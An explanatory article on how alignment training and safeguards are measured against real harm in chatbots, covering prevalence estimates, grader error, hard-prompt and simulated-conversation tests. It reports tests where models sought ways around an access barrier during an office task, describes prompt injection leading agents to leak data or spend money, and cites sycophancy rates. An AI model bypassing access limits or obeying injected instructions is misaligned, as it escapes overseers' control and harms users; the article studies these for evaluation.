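# How alignment research translates into measured reductions of harm in deployed AI systems

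## How a training method could lead to less harm

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Most people encounter its results in chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer in ordinary language. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that those three together had billions of monthly users by late 2025. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Skill at prediction does not make a model helpful or careful, so companies train it further. Some also publish figures for how much less often their chatbots respond badly after this training. Those figures don't measure whether fewer people come to harm as a result, which takes several kinds of evidence to establish.

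### Training the model and protecting around it

An alignment technique trains a model so that its own behaviour matches what its developers intend. An external safeguard adds a protection around the model without changing it, such as a filter, an age check or an alert to a human reviewer. ChatGPT has both. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with supportive language, and that separate classifiers (programs that label text) automatically block responses that go against that training. Layering protections in this way, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, limits the damage when any one of them fails.

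The best-known alignment technique is training from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. The gap between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on the examples. Labellers preferred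 the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Developers have since given part of the judging to AI models and changed what they reward. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI used a method called safe completions, which trains the model to help as far as it can within safety limits, sometimes with a partial answer.

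The InstructGPT team (Ouyang and colleagues) measured which outputs labellers preferred, along with truthfulness and some signs of toxicity. Early in the project, the team also tried to measure harm by asking labellers whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Labellers instead recorded things they could see on the page, such as sexual or violent content, or a remark unfit for a customer assistant. Companies that report on chatbot safety today have much the same difficulty judging harm from outputs alone.

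### An undesired response is not yet a harm

An undesired response is one that falls short of the developer's written standard for that type of conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls these standards taxonomies and measures how often the chatbot's answers depart from them, even in part. A harm, by contrast, is an injury or loss to a person. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops policy standards, draws a similar distinction. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury to someone's health, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. By these definitions, an undesired response in a risky conversation is at most a hazard until someone is hurt. Some undesired responses are not even hazards, since an answer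 that gives the right helpline in a cold tone may breach the standard without endangering anyone.

In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) points out that a safeguard can contain a failure before it reaches anyone, and that people can also be harmed by intended behaviour or misuse. A chatbot might meet every requirement of its standard and still leave a person worse off, because the standard was mistaken or because the person needed something no chatbot can give. Training a model harder on that standard would not help this person, and a count of undesired responses would miss the case.

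### The chain as a product

For harm that does pass through an undesired response, four quantities multiply together:

people harmed = people using the system × share of them in a risky situation × chance of an undesired response in that situation × chance that such a response injures someone

All four quantities must refer to the same period and the same unit, here one person in one risky situation. The chance of injury must cover only injuries that a response meeting the standard would have avoided. Otherwise the result would include people whose injuries had nothing to do with the chatbot.

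Versions of this calculation are standard in safety engineering. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from one use of a system by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the expected severity of the harm, and asks for separate evidence on each. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the failure rate by how common the relevant situation is and by the severity. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and note that current benchmarks provide only the failure rate.

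As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has a million users a month and one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 people, writes to it in a risky situation. If one in ten of those people receives an undesired response, and one in 100 of those responses leads to an injury, the expected number of injuries is one a month. A training method that halves the rate of undesired responses in risky conversations reduces this to one every two months, provided that the other three quantities stay the same. If the number of users also doubles, the expected number returns to one a month.

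Reducing the number of undesired responses can also change how dangerous the average one is. Suppose 90 of the 100 undesired responses were minor lapses that could injure nobody, and ten were serious, each with a one-in-ten chance of injury. Training that removes 50 of the minor lapses halves the undesired-response rate but prevents no injuries, because all ten serious responses remain and the average response is now twice as dangerous. Yu and colleagues make the general point that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

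How often people make a type of harmful request can matter more than how often a model fails to refuse it. Yu and colleagues combined the share of test requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse with how often such requests appear in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse about 2% of the self-harm requests and 15% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also more than 100 times as common in WildChat. Together, these figures imply roughly one self-harm failure per 90,000 queries of all kinds and one sexual-content failure per 110. These estimates don't account for severity, and WildChat's users are not a representative sample of chatbot users.

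### A person in a suicidal crisis

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure probability times the number of queries, so if two models fail at the same rate, the more widely used one is expected to fail more times in total. Yu and colleagues give an example from American teenagers' mental-health conversations. In test scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the mark for a good response 12.5% of the time. With an assumed platform share of 59% for OpenAI's model and 3% for Anthropic's, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's. The calculation relies on rough proxies, and Yu and colleagues say it does not estimate how many teenagers are harmed.

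Whether a user is in crisis depends mostly on things outside the product, such as illness, isolation and the price of a therapist. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Product decisions have some influence on who brings such a crisis to a chatbot, and for how long. Ghosh and colleagues argue that low barriers to use and single, authoritative-sounding answers encourage people to rely on chatbots too heavily. This is more an argument about design than a measurement of it, but it suggests that design changes could reduce this reliance, which retraining the model on better answers would not address.

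Training acts mainly when the model replies. If someone writes of wanting to hurt themselves, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings, refuse any request for instructions and steer the person towards help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. The company has acknowledged that this training can weaken over a long exchange. A model may give the hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. A classifier may then block that answer, although OpenAI has also found cases in which its classifiers underestimated the severity of the content. Because what reaches the person depends on both the model and the classifier, it is harder to tell how much of any improvement is due to training. When OpenAI reported an estimated 65% fall in the rate of undesired responses for self-harm and suicide, it had rolled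 out "additional safeguards and the improved model" over the same period, so the figure does not isolate the effect of training.

A person in crisis may also come back many times, so a rate per conversation understates their risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) shows a similar gap in real health conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. It rates between 21% and 26% of them as high-risk, yet in every country a majority of users had at least one. A simple calculation gives the same pattern. If each conversation independently had a one-in-five chance of being bad, someone who had five would have a two-in-three chance of at least one bad one.

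If the person does receive an undesired response, what happens next depends largely on other people. A friend may call, or the person may already have the number of a helpline, which is typically staffed around the clock by professionals or volunteers, according to OpenAI's help page on crisis lines. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional safeguard for this stage, which the company added in May 2026. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, trained staff aim to review the situation in under an hour and may send that contact a short notice that includes none of the chat. If the feature works, it lowers the chance that a bad answer ends in an injury, but tests of the model's answers would not detect the improvement because the answers themselves don't change.

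### Where published research has concentrated

Companies have published far more about training and testing models than about what happens to the people who use them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and an AI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and then used the model to assign each one to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which are mostly done before release.

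In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on areas where deployed systems carry high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found matches in about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. After adjustment for shared authorship, only six company papers dealt with behavioural issues such as persuasion or excessive agreeableness. Neither group had any papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots.

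These counts are rough. The search terms for medicine were words like "hospital" and "clinician", and no list included suicide or self-harm, so the search could have missed a paper on the crisis described above. The dataset leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's safety tests and protections, and it appears to lack the InstructGPT paper, one of the most cited in the field. More fundamentally, the counts cover only published work. A company may watch its deployed system closely and publish nothing, for fear of lawsuits or competitors, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. The counts also can't show whether work done before release reduces harm afterwards, but they do support the narrower conclusion that, up to March 2025, outsiders had little published evidence from which to judge.

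### What a credible claim has to pass

OpenAI describes its own procedure in five steps: define the problem, measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, mitigate the risk, and keep measuring. The results it reports are rates of conversations and responses. A claim that fewer people come to harm has further to go. Whoever makes it has to:

1. define the harm, and write down which responses count as undesired;
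2. measure how often the risky situation and the undesired response occur, and state the denominator;
3. change the model and test it before release, including for over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests;
4. forecast how often the new model will fail in real use;
5. check the forecast after release, and separate the effect of training from that of new filters or a changed mix of users;
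6. connect the change in responses to a change in injuries;
7. publish the result in enough detail for someone outside the company to test it.

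## Defining the harm and measuring how often it occurs

To measure how often its chatbot responds badly in real use, a company needs a written definition of a bad response, a sample of conversations, and a person or AI model to grade each message or response. Mistakes in any of these affect the measured rate, and they matter most when bad responses are rare.

### Writing the taxonomy

A taxonomy sets the standard for responses and defines which conversations count as sensitive. In October 2025 OpenAI published results for three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The mental-health taxonomy also covers milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. The emotional-reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing ideal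 responses, rating the chatbot's answers or advising on the approach.

Testing draft definitions on real conversations can show which categories are hard to apply. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes two such tests. The researchers labelled public conversations from WildChat by hand, compared their labels with Claude's, and revised the definitions until the two agreed more than 80% of the time. They merged psychotherapy with counselling because the categories overlapped. They also excluded requests to write content because the sample included many for material such as advertisements for coaching businesses.

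The wording of the standard also affects what a score means. OpenAI described its automated test results as the share of responses "compliant with our desired behaviors". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives almost identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but defines them as the share of responses without disallowed content. A correct but cold reply might meet only the second definition.

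### How far clinicians agree

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Researchers often allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 370 conversations as related to mental health or not. They agreed on 94%, but kappa was only 0.65 because most of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health, so the two would have agreed on about 83% by chance. If OpenAI's clinicians were all equally strict, they would agree by chance at least 50% of the time, and kappa would be at most 0.42–0.54.

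This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can interpret a score. Suppose every response has a correct label and clinicians make independent mistakes. Agreement of 71–77% would then mean that each clinician is right 82–87% of the time. If a clinician who is right 85% of the time rated a model whose true undesired-response rate fell from 40% to 20%, the measured rate would fall from 43% to 29%, a drop of about a third instead of a half. A model with no undesired responses would still have a measured rate of 15%.

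Disagreement between clinicians isn't always random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses on mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They rated the same response differently because each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy. Averaging such ratings blends different standards, and the result depends partly on which clinicians a company recruits.

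A narrower task can produce better results. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. An AI grader using the same rubric as experienced clinicians matched their consensus in the vast majority of cases. This is good evidence that a grader can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that following the rubric helps people in crisis.

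### Sampling conversations

A popular chatbot handles too many messages for people to read, so a team usually draws a sample and has an AI model label it. A simple random sample contains few risky messages, so the team can pick more of the messages that a quick risk score ranks highly, as long as it records each message's chance of selection and weights the results to compensate. A message that was ten times as likely to be selected then counts for a tenth as much.

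OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Category | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (same definition) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (same definition) |

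The two suicide figures use different definitions as well as different units, since the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one type of risk. OpenAI gave no margins of error and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new prevalence figures.

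### False alarms

Three measures describe a grader's mistakes. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly at-risk messages that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of all other messages that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly at risk.

Suppose 500 of 1,000,000 messages show suicidal ideation or intent, which is the 0.05% rate that OpenAI estimated. A grader with 95% recall finds 475 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,500 messages, or about 4,998. Only 475 of the 5,473 flagged messages are true positives, so precision is about 9%. Precision is low even though the grader rarely flags a harmless message, because there are about 2,000 harmless messages for every risky one.

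Precision improves when the condition is more common. Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental-health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by Slingshot employees, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the AI grader's labels. Six, or 1%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The grader flagged all six along with five others, for a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%. Its specificity was slightly lower than in the example above, but its precision was six times as high.

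Specificity can also vary between sets of messages. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by their employer, the health technology company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, its recall was 99.0% and its specificity 99.2%. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, recall was almost the same, but specificity fell to 85.9%. If 2% of messages concerned a crisis, precision would be about 72% based on the simulated results and about 12% based on the NVIDIA results.

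False alarms inflate per-user estimates more than per-message estimates. If a grader with 99.5% specificity checked every message separately, and its mistakes were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A team can lower that chance by requiring several flags or having the grader read whole conversations, but it may then miss someone who mentions a crisis only once.

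### Correcting the estimate

In the example, the grader flags 0.55% of messages, about 11 times the true prevalence. A team that knows the grader's error rates can correct for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

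Solving for the true prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0054725 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.995 − 1), which gives the correct 0.05%.

The method's weakness is that the team also has to estimate the error rates. If it estimated specificity at 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the same flags would give a prevalence of about 0.16%, three times as high. At 99.4%, the result would be below zero. An error in recall matters much less here. Assuming 85% instead of 95% would raise the estimate only from 0.05% to about 0.056%.

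To measure a specificity of around 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, a team would need human labels for roughly 19,000 randomly chosen harmless messages. Stamatis and colleagues had 594 harmless conversations, which gave a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 98.1% to 99.7%. The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because its denominator approaches zero and small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result.

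The labelled messages must also resemble the traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing them from the same sample as the main estimate and weighting them the same way, since a grader may do worse on high-risk messages than on a convenient test set. Accuracy can fall substantially on a new dataset, as the Verily filter's specificity did.

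A simpler way to reduce the problem is to have people check the flagged messages. In the example, clinicians could review all 5,473 and discard the false alarms, leaving 475, or 0.0475%. The remaining error would come from the 25 missed messages and the clinicians' mistakes. Privacy rules may prevent this review, and it requires staff to read many messages from people who are not in crisis.

### When a sample contains no cases

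A team that finds no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, often called the rule of three. Finding no failures in 600 samples therefore gives an upper bound of 0.5%, and a bound of 0.05% takes about 6,000 samples without a failure.

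Estimating how often a rare event occurs takes far more data than setting an upper limit on its rate. To measure a prevalence of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, a team would need about 770,000 randomly chosen messages, even with perfect labels. If one in ten at-risk messages received an undesired response, the failure would appear in only one of every 20,000 messages, and finding 100 examples would take about two million. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also runs tests on difficult conversations that it selects in advance.

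Ash gave crisis resources in all six risky conversations in the random sample of 600, and Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.5%. That rate is a share of all 600 conversations, most of which gave the chatbot no opportunity to fail in this way. For risky conversations alone, zero failures in six gives an upper bound of about 39%, calculated exactly because six is too few for the rule of three. Stronger evidence comes from another part of the study, in which clinicians confirmed 80 risky conversations that a separate safety classifier had missed. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

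The rule also assumes that the grader would have noticed any failure. A grader with 20% recall misses four in five failures, so zero flags in n samples would leave a bound of 15/n instead of 3/n. If nobody has measured the grader's recall, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a low-recall grader, used on AI agents that handle transactions, flagged nothing in one dataset. The paper concludes that a rate of zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true rate without independent human labels.

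### How Anthropic measures sensitive use

Anthropic has published several studies of personal conversations with Claude. The studies use a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. For open-ended questions, software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a summary of each group that leaves out identifying details. The researcher sees only the summaries and the percentages.

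Preventing people from reading the conversations protects users, but Anthropic acknowledges that it makes errors hard to catch and that the results depend on how a question is worded. In a 2026 pilot, outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use Claude differently. For its own study of emotional conversations, Anthropic had three people label 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. Their labels for the type of conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time. People who share a conversation as feedback may not be typical users, so the error rate could be different in ordinary traffic.

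Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and classified 2.9% as "affective", meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. The study left out delusions and conspiracy theories, so the 2.9% figure is not an estimate of how many users were in danger.

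A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put the share of people seeking personal guidance at about 6%. The new definition covered anyone asking what to do in their own life, including about money, careers and the law, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled. The researchers also reduced a million conversations to about 639,000 from unique users, so heavy users no longer counted several times.

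This second study also measured an undesired type of response, sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise). An automated grader found it in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance group, and the sycophantic ones were about 0.2% of the whole sample. The same conversations can therefore be reported as 25% or 0.2%, depending on whether they are counted as a share of relationship conversations or of the whole sample.

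*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In about one in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

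Besides counting risky responses, the researchers looked for signs that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted, such as the person acting on a false belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations and consider this a lower bound, since many people never return to the chat to describe what happened. The study's figures are less certain than they look. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match, and the headline figures depend on telling them apart. The initial screening also missed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations.

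### What the definition does to the figure

Differences between companies could reflect their users as well as their definitions. To isolate the effect of the definition, McBain and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. A real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of the conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, had some mental-health content.

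| Source | What it counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% |
| McBain and colleagues, narrow | Explicit help-seeking by a real person | ChatGPT conversations in WildChat | 0.21% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability | Claude conversations | about 0.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional or psychological motive | Claude conversations | 2.9% |
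| McBain and colleagues, broad | Any mental-health content | ChatGPT conversations in WildChat | 4.90% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance | Claude conversations, unique users | about 6% |

The RAND figures also show why correcting for false alarms matters. The 95% confidence interval for the broad definition is 4.84% to 4.95%, but it covers only sampling error. The AI classifier had 95% specificity when researchers checked it against human labels. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless conversations, and the correction gives a prevalence slightly below zero. The classifier was probably more specific on the full dataset than in the check, which used only 370 conversations and a single yes-or-no label. Still, the uncertainty is much wider than this interval.

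Prevalence also depends on who uses the product. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) combined people's chat histories with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among participants who scored 10 or more, and 3.1% among the rest. A company that attracts more users with depression could therefore see prevalence rise even if its definition and chatbot stayed the same.

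McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, clinical help-seeking and broader emotional conversations separately, because each calls for a different check. In a crisis, evaluators mainly need to check that the system detects it and directs the person to help. For clinical questions, they mainly need to check that the advice is accurate and includes a referral where appropriate. In broader conversations, they may need to look for emotional dependence, which a single response may not reveal.

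## Training the model to respond differently and testing it before release

Once a company has a written standard and knows how often its chatbot falls short, it can train the model to fail less often. Most methods still use a grader to score the model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score highly. The methods differ in where the prompts come from, what the grader rewards and which harm the developers want to prevent.

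### Expert examples and graded practice

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate expert-written answers, as in the first stage of InstructGPT's training. The ideal responses that clinicians wrote for OpenAI's mental-health work could be used this way, or a grader could compare the model's answers with them. Experts write slowly, so developers also have language models write practice conversations.

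In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI did this. The team picked 15 traits, including truthfulness and caution about irreversible mistakes, and 12 domains, including health, law and education. They gave a language model a description of one trait and one domain and had it write a realistic conversation in which neither a bland answer nor a refusal would be adequate. In one example, a user drafting a post about a supplement for Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the chatbot cited earlier is real. The grading criteria require a clear retraction and no invented citations.

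The team used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on graders' scores. A second model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that researchers had developed independently of the training data. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. A model whose extra conversations were all about health also improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception.

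That spread is valuable because developers can't write a practice conversation for every way a person might get hurt. But it has limits. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.1 between scores on different alignment tests, so a good score on one test is weak evidence about another.

### Safe completion and written specifications

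A model that can only comply or refuse has to sort every request into one of two groups, but many fit neither. For example, a question about the risks of a medicine might come from a carer or from someone in crisis. With safe completion, the grader focuses on the answer instead of the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released that September, counts a response as safe if neither its text nor any action the model takes breaks the company's policies. A refusal and a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part both pass, so a separate measure of helpfulness is needed to distinguish them.

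OpenAI can also set stricter limits for particular users. It trained Astra on a second, more cautious standard for biology and cybersecurity, and applies the cybersecurity version to accounts it considers higher risk. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, it trained the model to avoid romantic role-play and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

Rules like these can't cover every conversation, so OpenAI also trains Astra to reason from its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The training included many examples of how the principles apply in real situations, along with specific problems such as how to respond to signs of mental-health difficulties. Because the model reasons at length before it answers, it can consider which principle applies to a case that no example covered. This should help most when no single message reveals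 an intention to harm and the danger becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole.

After training finished, OpenAI built some tests to see whether the judgement carries over to new situations. In one, the model ran into a barrier during an office task, such as an error denying it access. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so the result doesn't show how much the specification contributed.

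### Training against automated attackers

Some people try to get a model to act against its training, which is known as jailbreaking. Others hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. This is called prompt injection, and it can lead the agent to leak data or spend someone's money. OpenAI prepares its models for both with automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red. These attackers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

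On a fixed set of attack prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help in 48.3% of the most severe violence cases and 10.3% of the most severe biology cases, while Astra did so in about 98% of both. The comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as letting the newest model move last, and OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent real traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This guards against a model that has merely learned one attacker's patterns, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

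Prompt-injection tests suggest that measured improvement depends heavily on which attacks are used. On OpenAI's own automated test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. On attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security company, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The ratios aren't strictly comparable because the two figures measure different things, but the larger gain on OpenAI's own test is consistent with training helping most against attacks that resemble those used in training.

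### Removing material from the training data

All these methods teach a model not to use something it has learned, but a developer can instead try to stop the model from learning it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes classifiers that help keep harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. If the filtering works, the model learns less that a jailbreak could elicit.

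Filtering training data suits material with no legitimate use. It is harder to apply to biology or computer security, where the same text can help a defender or an attacker, and removing it makes the model less useful to both. The effect of filtering is also hard to isolate, because a developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two.

### Hard-prompt tests

A random sample of ordinary conversations would usually contain too few failures to show whether training has improved the model. Recent models also scored so close to 100% on OpenAI's earlier safety tests that the tests could barely distinguish between them.

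OpenAI built a test called Production Benchmarks from difficult examples in real traffic, focusing on cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A grader checks each new answer against the company's policies. OpenAI runs the test with filters and other safeguards outside the model switched off.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of Astra's successor in late 2026, during the three weeks before its release. With the external biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. With full safeguards on, every version refused, so testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

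Because the prompts are chosen for difficulty, error rates on them are far higher than in real use. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's mental-health score on such a test had risen from 0.273 to 0.926. The older version's failure rate of about 73% on the test does not measure how often it gave bad answers in real conversations about mental health.

The percentage drop in a model's failures on test prompts doesn't carry over to real use. On prompts about self-harm intent, GPT-5's failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a drop of 47%. OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real traffic, but that estimate covered somewhat different conversations and also reflected new external safeguards.

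Testing a model on past failures can make it appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model fails at random half the time on 200 conversations, and a team keeps the 100 on which it failed. If the team ran the same model again, it would fail on only about 50 of them. OpenAI avoids this by rerunning older models on the same prompts as the new one. Still, a test made of old failures contains few conversations that older models handled well, so it may not reveal whether a new model does worse on those.

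Some of these tests are also small. The extremism scores in OpenAI's August update move in steps of about 0.019, as they would in a test of 53 conversations. If so, the apparent rise in failures from 5.7% to 9.4% is two more failed conversations.

### Simulated long conversations

A hard-prompt test grades only the model's final response in a fixed conversation. But someone in distress may write for hours, and each of the model's replies influences what they write next. To test such conversations, OpenAI simulates a user who talks with the model at length about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, responds to what it writes and tries to draw out bad answers. A grader then checks every reply, and the score is the share that comply with policy.

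The table below converts the scores in OpenAI's August update into failure rates for the new model and the one it replaced in ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, self-harm | 6.3% | 6.6% | No |
| Hard prompts, extremism | 5.7% | 9.4% | No |
| Hard prompts, sexual content | 3.0% | 8.6% | Yes |
| Simulated conversations, mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% | No |
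| Simulated conversations, emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | No |
| Simulated conversations, self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | Yes |

The two models scored almost the same on the hard-prompt test for self-harm, but the newer model failed three times as often in simulated conversations. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through 20 replies without one would be about 51% with the older model and about 12% with the newer one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would leave more conversations without any.

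OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that online experiments had shown no increase in undesired responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and promised to investigate the disparity. Simulated users may be more persistent than real ones, or the experiments may have included too few risky conversations to detect a change. OpenAI did not publish the size of the experiments or the rates of undesired responses. For sexual content, where the hard-prompt score had also worsened, the company added an external safeguard. It later reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation.

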